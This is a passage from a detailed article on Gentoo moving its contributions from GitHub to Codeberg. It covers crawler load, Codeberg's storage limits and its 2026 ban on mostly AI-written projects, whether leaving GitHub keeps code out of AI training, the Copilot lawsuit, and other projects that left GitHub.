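Web crawlers, the programs that companies use to collect pages for training LLMs and other purposes, add to the load. Codeberg complained in an older New Year letter about crawlers that scanned the whole site and caused traffic spikes, and by July 2026 it described them as a regular burden. The crawlers try to open every page, including every possible filter on a list of issues and every file at every point in a project's history, even if the file never changed. Many of these pages require a slow database query.

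Gentoo's repository contains more than 31,000 ebuilds and over a million commits, so a crawler that opened every ebuild at every commit would request about 30 billion pages, nearly all duplicates. It could get the same files with one `git clone`. Codeberg has responded with limits and outright blocks, which it admits also hinder legitimate users. Hosting Gentoo therefore takes more of Codeberg's resources than disk space alone, although the crawlers' operators are mostly to blame for the extra load.

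People have also attacked the site deliberately. In February 2025, attackers sent abusive email to its users, among other things. LWN's *Codeberg responds to hate attacks* quotes the association's reply, in which it blamed the extreme right for targeting members of Codeberg's communities over their ethnicity, gender, politics and other characteristics.

A problem with Codeberg's domain name, not its hardware, caused the outage of 18 November 2026. *Doména codeberg.org zmizela z DNS* (Netolish, 2026) reports that codeberg.org disappeared at 05:52 UTC from the DNS, the directory that browsers and git use to find a server's address. Codeberg (2026) announced that the domain had vanished from its account with NameSilo, the company that registered it. The association could find no suspicious logins. It had paid for the domain until July 2028 and had received no warning by email, according to OpenNET's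 *Домен Git-хостинга Codeberg заблокирован регистратором* (2026).

NameSilo had suspended the domain and passed the case to its abuse team. Codeberg considered moving to its other address, codeberg.eu, but dropped the idea, according to Linuxiac. Developers would have had to change the address in their git settings, two-factor logins would have caused trouble, and a reliable second domain would have taken much more than a few hours to set up. The suspension ended after several hours. Two days later, heise online's *GitHub-Alternative gesperrt* (2026) reported that the apparent cause was an email from the United States.

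A Gentoo contributor who tried to push a change to Codeberg that morning would have got an error, but Gentoo's developers could still commit to their own server, and users could still update. The outage lasted several hours, compared with the five days Gentoo spent without GitHub in 2018. Codeberg writes on its Liberapay page that it avoids relying on commercial services to run the site. But it still needs a registrar, and the outage showed that this one could take the whole site offline without asking the association's members or board.

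### Storage limits and the answer to Gentoo

Codeberg announced default storage limits in *More power for you* in October 2024 and explained them again in May 2025. Each user or organization gets 750 MiB for git repositories and 1.5 GiB more for packages, releases, attachments and other large files. Private repositories and personal ones, such as a user's own website, should not exceed 100 MiB in total.

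These are thresholds for asking permission more than hard limits. Codeberg writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that "there is no quota for valid use-cases" and that it doesn't want to make money from the limits. It asks anyone who needs more to request it first in a public list. Codeberg reviews larger projects and may refuse them if it finds their use unreasonable or they slow the site for others.

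Gentoo needed an exception to Codeberg's default size limit. If its repository takes up 20 GiB, one estimate for the GitHub copy, it is 27 times the limit. Even a well-packed copy of 2 GiB would be almost three times the limit. The Gentoo Council's summary for October 2025 links to the request, number 868 in Codeberg's list, and records the reply. Codeberg's board said that the size was not an immediate problem, in the summary's words, "if activity is in good faith". The board expected no major issues and would respond if any arose.

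The answer is friendly but doesn't promise Gentoo a fixed amount of storage or traffic. "Good faith" presumably means that Gentoo should use the site to develop its system and not as a source of free bandwidth, though the summary doesn't define it. One problem was the 27 forks that led Codeberg to ask Gentoo to disable forking. At 20 GiB each, they would have filled about 7 percent of one of the 8-terabyte drives Codeberg had bought the year before. In practice they would have taken up more space, because a storage system spread over several servers, like Codeberg's, normally keeps extra copies.

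### Why user downloads stay elsewhere

Gentoo keeps its contribution mirror separate from the copy of the repository that users download updates from. The user copy is much heavier to host, partly because it includes a metadata cache with one small file for each ebuild. Portage needs the dependencies and other details of many ebuilds to work out what to install. With more than 31,000 ebuilds, running each one in bash to get these details would take a long time on every user's machine, so Gentoo does this once on its own servers and distributes the results in the cache.

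The cache also makes the history grow faster. If a developer changes code that 3,000 ebuilds share, the commit in the development repository may affect a single file, but in the user copy Gentoo also has to update the cache files of all 3,000 ebuilds. Contributors don't need these files to propose a change, so leaving them out of the Codeberg mirror doesn't hinder them.

Contributions and user updates differ even more in the traffic they generate. The Codeberg mirror received roughly ten pull requests a day in its first weeks, while even 10,000 Gentoo machines fetching updates once a day would send about seven requests a minute around the clock. By default, users get their updates from Gentoo's own network of servers, so the move doesn't put this load on Codeberg. The load would be negligible for a company the size of Microsoft, but large and permanent for three servers that run on donations.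 It would also do nothing for collaboration, and imposing it would be hard to call good faith.

In March 2025, three months before their thread about leaving GitHub, Gentoo's developers discussed who should carry such traffic. The 28-message discussion was about the mirrors Gentoo kept of many ebuild repositories. Jay Faulkner was surprised that free hosting from somebody else was not among the reasons for having the mirrors. Faulkner also expected that changing them would send more requests to Gentoo's own git servers, and asked whether those servers had the capacity. Górny (2025), in *The uncertain future of repository mirrors*, answered that most of the mirrored repositories weren't on Gentoo's server. He wrote that this was part of the problem because "we're already seeing git incompatibilities between Codeberg and GitHub".

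So before Górny proposed using Codeberg for contributions, he knew that copying repositories between the two forges could cause trouble. The main repository avoids this problem because Gentoo pushes it from its own server to each forge.

### The July 2026 rule on AI-written projects

In July 2026, five months after Gentoo's arrival, Codeberg's members voted on two motions about AI. One, which passed, committed the association never to train AI models on its users' code or data. The other, which was more controversial, changed the site's terms of use. Borisov, in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*, quotes the new clause, which forbids users to share any project that would "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI and lists Claude and OpenAI Codex as examples. The clause justifies the ban on the grounds that such projects have "an unclear copyright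 status" and "little safeguards to ensure that they do not include harmful code".

Voting lasted 14 days and ended on 22 July, with 358 members in favour, 144 against and 14 abstaining. Codeberg put the turnout at about half of its active members, which implies that a little over 1,000 could have voted. That is a high turnout for this kind of organization. Robertson found that 112 of 1,134 members took part in the 2026 assembly of TYPO3, a free system for managing websites, although Codeberg's members had two weeks to vote online. One member complained afterwards that the assembly had allowed only a few minutes of questions about a text that was already final. Most of the site's users could not vote. It had more than 200,000 accounts, about 390 for every member who voted.

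The association's blog post gives many more reasons than the clause does. Crawlers strain the servers, and demand from AI companies has driven up the price of drives and memory. Some AI-written projects have one developer and almost no users, but run as many tests and store as many large files as some of the biggest community projects on the site. Maintainers spend hours on poor AI contributions, and people who did their own work face accusations of using a chatbot. Codeberg also objects to "license laundering", in which a model reproduces code without the conditions its author attached.

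Several of these complaints are reasonable but don't support this rule. Crawlers will visit Codeberg whether or not it hosts AI-written projects, and deleting such projects won't make drives much cheaper. The argument about wasteful projects is more relevant, but Codeberg already had storage limits and the right to refuse unreasonable use, and it could apply both without asking who wrote the code.

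Codeberg's better argument is that the site is meant for software that people improve together. It fears that more and more programmers will instead generate a program for a single purpose, share it and never touch it again. Members may not want to pay to host such a project, even if it stays well within the storage limits. *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (Sneddon, 2026) compares the decision with a similar one at Flathub, an app store for Linux, which acted to protect its volunteer reviewers. Codeberg doesn't review projects before hosting them, so it has more reason to worry about cost and purpose.

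### Enforcement

Codeberg promised that there would be no mass deletion and does not plan to spend much time or money scanning the site for AI-written code. Its moderators will work out the details from individual cases. In the meantime, it has published informal guidelines that are considerably milder than the clause.

A project is unlikely to be in trouble if an active community looks after it or if it has a substantial history from before LLMs. A maintainer who accepts some AI-written contributions doesn't need to worry either, provided the project doesn't otherwise rely heavily on LLMs. Codeberg discourages small experiments and personal scripts written with AI, but will probably tolerate them. Projects may have to find another host if AI agents create them on their own, if their maintainers use LLMs heavily, or if they use far more resources than the people involved could have needed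 for handwritten code.

Under the clause, whether a project is allowed depends on how much of its code a machine wrote. Borisov points out that the clause has no exception for code that a person has since reviewed, and that Codeberg has not explained how it will measure "mostly". The guidelines give more weight to whether anybody cares for the project and how much it costs to host. This is a better test, but moderators can change informal guidance far more easily than the terms of use.

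At least one project, the web browser Helium, left Codeberg, removing its mirrors in August (Sudhanshu K, 2026, *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto*). Codeberg had also banned cryptocurrency projects that summer. The forge SourceHut followed Codeberg's example. After a discussion with its users, it announced in August that it would change its terms to restrict LLMs (SourceHut, 2026).

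### How the rule affects Gentoo

The rule almost certainly doesn't threaten Gentoo's mirror. Gentoo has an active community and two decades of history that predate AI coding tools, and it has banned AI-assisted contributions since 2024. Its repository is large, but hundreds of people have written it over many years, so the guideline about disproportionate resources doesn't apply either.

A harder case is Gentoo's packaging of programs that other people wrote with AI. Codeberg's guidelines mention AI-written tools for using LLMs among the projects that may be unwelcome, and Gentoo's ban deliberately doesn't cover such programs. But the mirror contains only the ebuilds for these programs. An ebuild that a person wrote isn't AI-written code, even if it installs a program that couldn't have its own repository on Codeberg.

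The guidelines could even help Gentoo. Their list of unwelcome behaviour includes sending AI-written contributions to a project that forbids them. If someone repeatedly sent AI-written ebuilds, Gentoo could reject them under its own ban and complain to Codeberg's moderators. Gentoo would still have to notice that a model had written the ebuilds, which is the difficult part. But Codeberg's rules support Gentoo's ban, whereas GitHub was offering contributors Copilot.

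### Whether a host should be neutral

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, wants GitHub to have serious competitors and was disappointed by the vote. Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, accepts that the association had every right to make its decision, but argues that a vote doesn't guarantee a wise result, or one that is good for people who already depend on the site. He most wants a host to be predictable, dependable and "reasonably neutral" towards legal open source software. A democratic host without a clear constitution, he writes, can be worse at this than a corporation.

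He also thinks the word "mostly" is unworkable, because he couldn't reliably say what share of his own recent projects a model had written. Suppose a model writes 1,000 lines, a programmer rewrites 400 of them, and the model then reorganizes the whole file. Counting the last author of each line may give 100 percent AI, while counting where the ideas came from may give less than half. Git records who committed each line, but not how it was written.

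Ronacher would have preferred a stricter rule, or one aimed directly at automated spam and excessive use of resources. He expects that the current wording will leave too much to moderators and that Codeberg's community will be harsher than the terms, so some maintainers will feel unwelcome even if they comply. He also believes that programmers could use LLMs to take back control from large companies, and that the free software world shouldn't split over the technology.

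Codeberg partly answers this in its post. It admits that it can't give developers an easy answer, and offers the guidelines to show that it won't judge a project by a percentage. Codeberg also never aimed to be neutral. It has always existed for free and open source work, restricts private repositories, and describes itself as a place where people collaborate. A member who pays for the servers can reasonably object to paying for programs that nobody maintains.

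Ronacher is right about the wording, though. A rule about resources and abandoned projects would have matched Codeberg's reasons more closely and been easier to apply. His point about predictability is also fair, even for projects that agree with the members today, because a few hundred votes changed the terms in two weeks and could change them again. GitHub's users have even less protection, since they had no vote on any of the Copilot features. Gentoo is in a better position than most projects on either site because it keeps its primary repository elsewhere and could move its pull requests again.

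The programmer Lalit Maganti was less surprised by the decision than by how many people took it as a betrayal. He argues in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* (2026) that these people had wanted Codeberg to be a better GitHub for everyone, which it never claimed to be. In his view, few of the many sites that can store a git repository can also host a community. Most programmers already have a GitHub account and know how to report a bug there, and they used to come across new projects through people they followed. No alternative has reproduced this on a similar scale.

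Maganti finds GitLab even more corporate than GitHub, and he says SourceHut relies on an email workflow that most GitHub users don't know. Radicle shares repositories directly between users' computers, but people have to install its software before they can report a bug. Forgejo's developers are working on a way to connect separate sites, which could eventually let people contribute without opening an account on each, but it is still experimental. Maganti has run his own forge for years but wouldn't use it for a project that needed help from strangers, because few people would register just to report something small.

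This is a drawback of leaving GitHub, and Codeberg's rule adds to it. A programmer who writes personal projects with AI can't rely on keeping them on Codeberg, so anyone who also contributes to Gentoo may need accounts on two forges. But Gentoo depends less than most projects on being discovered on GitHub. People who write ebuilds generally use Gentoo already and know where to find it, and the number of pull requests in the spring suggests that many of them were willing to register on Codeberg. Maganti's argument applies more strongly to a small, new, unknown program.

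## Whether leaving GitHub keeps Gentoo's code out of AI training

Gentoo complained of pressure to use Copilot, but several news sites cited AI training as a reason for the move. In *Gentoo Linux Begins Codeberg Migration In Moving Away From GitHub, Avoiding Copilot*, Phoronix reported in February 2026 that the migration "was motivated by Microsoft's Copilot training on GitHub repositories". PC Gamer's *After Microsoft couldn't keep its AI hands to itself*, which credits Phoronix, quotes Gentoo correctly but adds Microsoft's demand for training data as a motive. Linux Journal's *Gentoo Charts a New Path* lists training among the worries that Copilot had raised in open source communities, but doesn't show that Gentoo shared it.

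A project may object to the pressure to use Copilot on the pages where people contribute, or to a company training Copilot on its code. Moving contributions to Codeberg removes most of the pressure but does very little to prevent the training.

The record suggests that Gentoo's motive was pressure to use Copilot. Gentoo's January statement, which Slashdot quotes at length, doesn't mention training, and neither do the four complaints that Górny put to the Gentoo Council in July 2025. heise reported training separately, as something that bothers many open source projects. Phoronix may have misread the announcement, since "Copilot usage for our repositories" can sound like Copilot's use of the code in them.

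AI training bothers some Gentoo developers, and copyright was one of the reasons for Gentoo's ban on AI contributions. But in 2022, when developers discussed leaving GitHub over training, several, including Górny, thought leaving would achieve nothing.

### The debate of July 2022

On 14 July 2022, William Hubbs wrote to Gentoo's project mailing list about Copilot. Hubbs understood that GitHub had trained it on all of the site's public code, and worried that projects under the GPL couldn't opt out. The GPL, the free licence that covers Gentoo's ebuilds, lets anyone change and share the code, but anyone who distributes a modified version must use the same terms. Hubbs asked whether Gentoo was happy for Copilot to carry such code into proprietary programs. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit that supports free software projects, had just urged developers to leave GitHub over this.

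Górny was one of nine people who exchanged 20 messages on the subject in five days. Rich Freeman answered about an hour after Hubbs's opening message. He saw no direct benefit in leaving, because Gentoo's code would "inevitably" still be on GitHub and GitHub would still train on it. John Helmert III questioned "inevitably", writing that the project could delete everything it had on GitHub if most of its activity moved elsewhere. Freeman replied that somebody would eventually push a copy back, with its history, and that this would be legal.

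A participant called Anna objected that deleting the repositories would break updates for hundreds of users whose machines fetched them from GitHub. Anna estimated that GitHub's copy was about 100 times faster than Gentoo's own public git server, which had no worldwide network of servers behind it. Hubbs answered that Gentoo had only ever promised to rely on its own servers, and that users should know the GitHub copy could disappear at any time.

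Matthias Maier saw no way to keep a public repository out of machine learning. He said GitHub had at least told people what it was doing, whereas Amazon had trained a competing tool on open source code that it didn't identify. Roy Bamford argued that the GPL leaves it to users to respect the licence. Trying to prevent violations in advance, he said, would resemble the digital locks that publishers put on films and music, which free software programmers dislike. Górny asked whether Gentoo should make "a pointless gesture" that would only harm its contributors.

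Three years later, Górny asked the Council to consider the same move, though he may not have changed his mind about training. By 2025, Copilot appeared throughout GitHub's pages and some contributors refused to use the site, so leaving could now help contributors instead of harming them.

The argument against leaving over training can be set out like this:

1. GitHub trains its models on public code stored on its site.
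2. If Gentoo stops putting its code there, other people will.
3. AI companies can also collect public code from other sites.
4. Leaving GitHub therefore won't keep Gentoo's code out of AI training.

Górny went further and called leaving pointless. That doesn't follow, because a project can have other reasons to leave. Hubbs thought other people's uploads were irrelevant, since the question was only where Gentoo itself should keep its code and accept pull requests.

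### What GitHub uses for training

GitHub's own statements confirm that it trains on public code. In March 2026, it wrote that it had built its first Copilot models from publicly available data and hand-crafted code samples. Under the terms of service that took effect on 27 April, anyone who posts content on the site gives GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, permission to train AI models on it. Users also agree not to assert their right to credit in ways that would interfere with this permission. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), which came too late to have influenced Gentoo's decision, presents the wording on AI as a clarification.

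GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories. But if someone shares private code with Copilot, GitHub treats it like anything else people type into the tool.

Since 24 April, GitHub has trained AI models on what people on Copilot's individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) enter and receive, unless they opt out in their privacy settings. This includes prompts, suggestions they accept or edit, the code around their cursor, file names and the structure of the repository. Opting out stops collection only from the day a user does it. Users who had already refused to share data for product improvement remain opted out. Customers on business and enterprise plans are exempt.

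The Copilot opt-out covers what a person exchanges with Copilot, and the terms expressly exclude code stored in public repositories from it. GitHub could still train on every ebuild in the mirror even if every Gentoo developer opted out.

Another setting, content exclusion, lets administrators on business and enterprise plans stop Copilot from reading certain files while it helps someone, but it doesn't withdraw a public repository from training. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced in September that the setting now works in two more Copilot programs.

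Companies that keep their code private are therefore much better protected than projects that give theirs away. Ulrich Mueller complained of a double standard in 2022. He quoted the Conservancy, which had asked GitHub and Microsoft why they hadn't also trained Copilot on Microsoft's proprietary code, such as Office, if training raised no licensing problems. The Conservancy had received no answer. GitHub wrote in March that it had spent the past year adding data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot to its training, a partial step that still falls well short of training on Office's stored source code.

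### Copies of Gentoo's code

Freeman predicted that other people would put Gentoo's code on GitHub, and they have now made many forks of the main repository there. If Gentoo had deleted its own copy, as Helmert suggested, the forks would have stayed. Under GitHub's terms, the permissions a user grants end when the user removes the content, unless somebody else has forked it.

New ebuilds might take a while to reach the forks, but this would hardly matter for training. At the 2025 rate, a month-old copy lacks about 9,400 commits, or less than 1 percent of the repository's history, and a single push can add them all.

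For now, outsiders don't need to do this, because Gentoo has kept its own mirror on GitHub. Turning off pull requests there would leave the code just as available for training. Deleting the mirror would remove the freshest copy, but it would cause some inconvenience to the users Anna had in mind. Gentoo's own servers would also have to take on their traffic, and Rudra reported in October that the project is looking for new hosts. But most Gentoo machines don't update from GitHub by default, and users can change a setting on those that do. Anna's objection is therefore a fairly weak reason to keep the mirror forever, though it is a good reason to give users plenty of notice.

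Companies that train AI can also find the code elsewhere. Codeberg has promised not to train models on its users' work and tries to keep crawlers out, but it can't stop all of them. Gentoo's public git server lets anyone download the whole repository without an account. An AI company could also get the current ebuilds from any Gentoo user, since every user has a copy.

Other companies can also train on the copies on GitHub. GitHub's terms do not restrict third parties' lawful use of public repositories. The only condition is that a company with at least 700 million monthly users that collects public content from GitHub to train a commercial AI system must let GitHub collect the company's public content in return.

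Leaving GitHub also would not change the models that companies have already trained on Gentoo's code. The project would have to stop publishing its future code to keep it out of training, but Gentoo's users need the ebuilds, so Freeman and Maier were right about code.

### What leaving can still change

Their argument works less well for pull request discussions. Git doesn't store these, so pushing Gentoo's history to GitHub doesn't copy them. Freeman himself set pull requests aside in 2022 because they were "effectively stored only there". When a contributor uses Codeberg instead, GitHub doesn't get the discussion.

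Reviews could be valuable training data. A good one includes a faulty ebuild, an explanation of the fault and a corrected version, so a model can learn more from it than from the finished file. Codeberg's discussions are also public, so a persistent crawler can still collect them page by page, and GitHub still has the older reviews.

It is unclear whether GitHub trains on these discussions. GitHub has said its programme for Copilot data excludes "issues" and "discussions", but it didn't mention pull request comments. The permission in its terms is broad enough to cover anything users post publicly, including comments.

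A contributor who submits an ebuild on Codeberg instead of GitHub also avoids giving GitHub express permission to train on it. A stranger who later copies the ebuild to GitHub can't give that permission for them, because under GitHub's terms, users who copy a repository license only their own changes and not other people's underlying work. GitHub would need some other legal basis for training on the ebuild, such as its free licence or an exception in copyright law.

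(Gentoo's own GitHub mirror is a murkier case. A program fills it with the work of hundreds of people, some of whom may never have accepted GitHub's terms.)

The move makes less difference to the data GitHub collects from people who use Copilot. Codeberg has no Copilot, so a contributor with a free plan can no longer chat with it on a pull request's page. But they can still download Gentoo's repository and ask Copilot about a line of code in their editor. GitHub may then collect the surrounding code and the file names, and train on them unless the person has opted out. Gentoo's ban on AI assistance probably keeps more of this data from GitHub than the move does.

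Leaving could also serve as a public refusal, whatever its effect on the models. Freeman described this as a choice between principle and practicality. He expected that if people couldn't submit work on GitHub, more of them would give up on Gentoo than on GitHub. The number of pull requests on Codeberg last spring suggests that he was too pessimistic, although Gentoo still had its GitHub mirror at the time, so contributors didn't really have to choose.

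The move is a muddled protest against AI training, because Gentoo never announced it as one. Anyone who took it that way probably got the idea from the press. James Le Cuirot told the mailing list in 2022 that he was happy to move to another forge, GitLab, but wanted Gentoo to do it "for the right reasons". Pressure to use Copilot is a better reason to leave than training, because changing forges can relieve that pressure.

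### Licences and the courts

Contributors who use Codeberg withhold the permission in GitHub's terms, but this matters only if a company needs permission to train on their code. The GPL sets conditions for copying, changing and distributing software and doesn't mention AI. In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. If it does, AI companies can ignore the licence's conditions when they train. If it doesn't, GitHub could still point to the permission in its terms, but a competitor that had collected the same code couldn't.

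The lawsuit over Copilot hasn't resolved this. A group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022. By the time of the appeal they had three claims left, two for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing or altering the information that identifies a work's author and licence. The programmers gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word without that information.

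On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal of this third claim. Miller (2026) wrote for the three judges in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing anything from an existing copy. The judges accepted that the programmers faced enough risk of harm to bring the claim. They declined to consider a separate theory about the code that goes into the model because the programmers had not properly raised it.

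In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. Mullin saw it as a win for programmers because the plaintiffs had tried to stretch a narrow rule into a new source of liability. The ruling is less welcome for programmers who mainly want credit for their work. If a model's output counts as a new work even when it closely matches their code, this law won't help them get that credit.

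The Ninth Circuit appeal concerned only part of the case, although Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that the court had affirmed the dismissal of "a case". The judges did not decide the contract claims. They also did not decide whether training on public code infringes copyright, which was not among the three claims.

Courts have considered AI training in other cases, with mixed results. A federal judge in California found that Meta made fair use of 13 authors' work when it trained its AI on it without their consent. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the authors asked for permission to appeal, pointing out that judges had already disagreed on the question. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a defunct legal research company but stressed that the case was not about generative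 AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers still expected others to test the court's reasoning in AI lawsuits almost immediately.

GitHub leaves much of the risk with its users. In its terms, it warns them that Copilot's output may resemble code under someone else's licence and makes them responsible for finding out whether they need permission to use it.

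## Other projects that left GitHub or stayed

On 26 November 2025, almost six weeks before Gentoo announced its plan, the programming language Zig moved its main repository from GitHub to Codeberg. The main complaint in the Zig Software Foundation's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) is about GitHub's test service, GitHub Actions, rather than Copilot, even though Zig also bans contributions made with LLMs.

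GitHub Actions was choosing jobs to run "seemingly at random", and Zig's developers couldn't intervene by hand. The backlog grew so long that even commits on the main branch went untested. Zig could have bought more test machines, but it didn't want to spend donations that way. The post also calls GitHub's pages sluggish and often broken, and mentions the company's relationship with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

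In the post, the foundation also looked forward, "as a bonus", to fewer violations of Zig's AI ban on Codeberg. It blamed past violations partly on GitHub's heavy promotion of issues drafted with Copilot.

Zig made its GitHub repository read-only the same day. It left the old issues there and started numbering new ones on Codeberg at 30,000, so no two issues would share a number. Zig promised to keep looking at the pull requests already open on GitHub, and contributors could leave them there unless they needed to change or discuss them.

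Zig left GitHub much more completely than Gentoo did, which made it more dependent on its new host. When Codeberg's domain disappeared for several hours in November 2026, Gentoo's developers could still push to their own server, while Zig's would have had to wait or agree on a temporary place to work.

### Outages at GitHub

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, had used GitHub almost every day since 2008. In *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, Hashimoto (2026) says he kept a journal for a month and marked each day an outage interfered with his work. Almost every day had a mark. On the day he wrote the post, he had been unable to review pull requests for about two hours.

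Mitchell Hashimoto announced Ghostty's departure from GitHub on 28 April and didn't mention Copilot. He hadn't chosen a new host yet and was still talking to several, some commercial and some built on free software. He planned to move Ghostty gradually and keep a read-only mirror on GitHub, where his personal projects would also stay for the time being.

Anita Graser made a similar complaint about GitHub in September. After testing Codeberg for more than a year, she decided to move MovingPandas, a smaller project that provides a Python library for analysing movement data. She was happy with Codeberg and had noticed GitHub's performance decline further (Graser, 2026).

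In April, GitHub's chief technology officer, Fedorov (2026), acknowledged the problem and apologised to users in *An update on GitHub availability*. According to Dolezal, GitHub had started planning for ten times its capacity in October 2025, and by February it thought it needed to design for thirty times. It attributed the acceleration to AI agents that write code. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reported that GitHub would now prioritise availability, then capacity, then new features.

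The worst outage followed on 17 August and lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, Fedorov explained that traffic had reached a new peak and that a critical component in a data centre had failed to scale with it. People couldn't log in, and the trouble spread to pull requests, issues and Actions. Copilot took longer than most services to recover. Its errors made users' programs resend requests, which added traffic, and engineers had to stop the repeated requests before they could restore the service safely.

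GitHub described this outage and an Actions failure on 6 August as "capacity failures at their core". Monthly commits had more than doubled since April, to 2.9 billion, but GitHub said growth did not excuse the outages.

However, some failures could happen even on a site that wasn't growing. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts on GitHub’s Sept 23 incident*, discusses an outage that began with failed database maintenance. The system then switched automatically to another database, and after that several copies could no longer keep up to date. The resulting shortage of database capacity caused errors for about three hours and delays for much longer.

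It is hard to tell whether GitHub is becoming more reliable. GitHub (2026) counted eight incidents in July. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counted only two in September, but Oleksy's October count was eight again. These totals count a brief slowdown the same as a lost working day, so they are a poor guide to how much work people lost.

### Bitcoin Core and the case for staying

On 21 June 2026, the developer TheBlueMatt suggested that Bitcoin Core, the main software behind the Bitcoin network, consider leaving GitHub. In *Migrating Off GitHub*, TheBlueMatt (2026) complained of outages, slow pages and banned accounts. At least three or four newcomers had sent legitimate pull requests, made with some AI help, to LDK, a related project for building Bitcoin payment software. GitHub banned them immediately and deleted their pull requests, and LDK couldn't recover the code.

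GitHub then barred the whole LDK project from Actions in the middle of a release, citing violations of its terms that it never specified. TheBlueMatt acknowledged that GitHub was struggling to contain a huge increase in traffic from AI agents. If that is why GitHub had become so quick to ban people, LDK had almost the opposite problem from Gentoo, which objected that GitHub encouraged contributors to use AI. LDK lost contributors who had used AI in good faith.

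TheBlueMatt wanted Bitcoin Core to run its own copy of Forgejo or share one with rust-bitcoin, a related project. Several developers liked the idea. Nobody proposed Codeberg, and it banned cryptocurrency projects that summer.

One participant, nkaretnikov, advised Bitcoin Core against moving early. Another host might develop the same problems once enough projects had moved there, and GitHub was handling servers and security that volunteers would otherwise have to manage. nkaretnikov thought that if Bitcoin Core itself wasn't suffering, it should just prepare a backup plan. TheBlueMatt replied that moving is much easier before you are forced to, because you can choose the timing.

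A member of the project, achow101, thought the main obstacle was finding somebody to pay for and run the server. A public site would practically require a full-time administrator, and even then it might not do better than GitHub. This is the strongest argument for staying, at least for a project with no servers of its own. GitHub can be down for hours a month and still take up less of volunteers' time than a server they maintain themselves.

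Another member, willcl-ark, made the backup plan more realistic by modifying Forgejo to import an archive of Bitcoin Core's issues and pull requests, creating a read-only copy that updates every hour. The copy showed that the project had the data it would need if GitHub banned it, though willcl-ark was not proposing a move. A month after the discussion began, members had not reached a decision.

### Guix and Haskell

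Of these projects, Guix is the most similar to Gentoo, since it is also a Linux distribution whose volunteers keep their package definitions in a shared repository. Guix moved to Codeberg too, but from Savannah, a hosting site run by the GNU free software project, and from an email-based workflow. Its members accepted the plan on 7 May 2025, twelve days before GitHub released its coding agent and Copilot-drafted issues. Of the 49 people entitled to vote, 33 did, and none disapproved.

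The plan Courtès describes in *Migrating repositories, issues, and patches to Codeberg* doesn't give AI as a reason for the move. Email required no account, which had made it seem simple, but anyone with several related patches had to send an introductory message and wait for the tracker to assign a number before sending the patches. People had to close finished reports by hand and sometimes forgot. Newcomers found the process unfamiliar, and contributors with a decade of experience struggled to follow the discussions that concerned them.

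Guix moved to Codeberg to get conveniences that GitHub's users already had. It planned to move 15 repositories within 30 days and to accept bug reports and patches both by email and on Codeberg until the end of 2025. After that, it would stop accepting new ones by email, except for occasional patches from people who couldn't use Codeberg. Gentoo has not announced a date when it will stop accepting contributions on GitHub.

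Guix also made Codeberg the official address of its main repository and planned for users' machines to fetch updates from there, perhaps through a redirect from Guix's own domain. That puts more load on Codeberg per user than Gentoo's contribution mirror does, and means that Codeberg's outages affect those users. The proposal acknowledges that Codeberg could go bankrupt or have trouble governing itself, and suggests that Guix support the association financially or join as a voting member. Guix considered self-hosting but decided that its administrators already had enough to do.

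In 2026, somebody opened a Codeberg organization for projects written in the programming language Haskell. The announcement, *Haskell on Codeberg*, presented it as an option for people wanting to leave an "increasingly unstable platform". It also warned that Codeberg's restrictions on AI-written and cryptocurrency projects made it unsuitable for some. GHCup, a program that installs the Haskell compiler and related tools, moved there along with its graphical version, but the language as a whole did not leave GitHub.

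Some Haskell programmers complained that this would scatter projects over more sites, and one wrote that Codeberg was "barely breathing at times". Another tried to search GHCup's issues there and got an error, because Codeberg was limiting searches while it dealt with a large number of requests. Registering an account solved the problem. Somebody pointed out that GitHub restricts anonymous visitors too, but the complaint is still a reason not to expect Codeberg to be more reliable.

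### How small the departures are

These moves are tiny compared with GitHub's growth. In October 2025 GitHub had more than 180 million users and 630 million projects, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). By August 2026 people and their programs were creating about 24 million repositories on the site each month. At that rate, GitHub adds about 300,000 repositories every nine hours, as many as Codeberg had in total in November 2025.

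Later figures are larger still, but they don't fit GitHub's August account. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026) gives 7.38 billion commits for September and 34.3 billion for the twelve months to the end of that month. Suppose that GitHub received 1.4 billion commits a month until April and 2.9 billion in every month from May to August, which is generous. Adding September's 7.38 billion gives

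7 × 1.4 + 4 × 2.9 + 7.38 ≈ 28.8 billion,

still well below 34.3 billion. The newer figures therefore probably count commits differently, and it would be wrong to conclude that activity more than doubled between August and September.

GitHub's volume of activity is a poor measure of whether maintainers are content there. AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of pull requests in September, up from 17 percent in March. An agent that makes a thousand commits in a private repository adds more to GitHub's total than a volunteer who reviews a difficult change. GitHub could therefore lose many of the people who made it useful to open source projects while its totals kept rising, though a handful of departures doesn't show that this is happening.

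### What leaving costs

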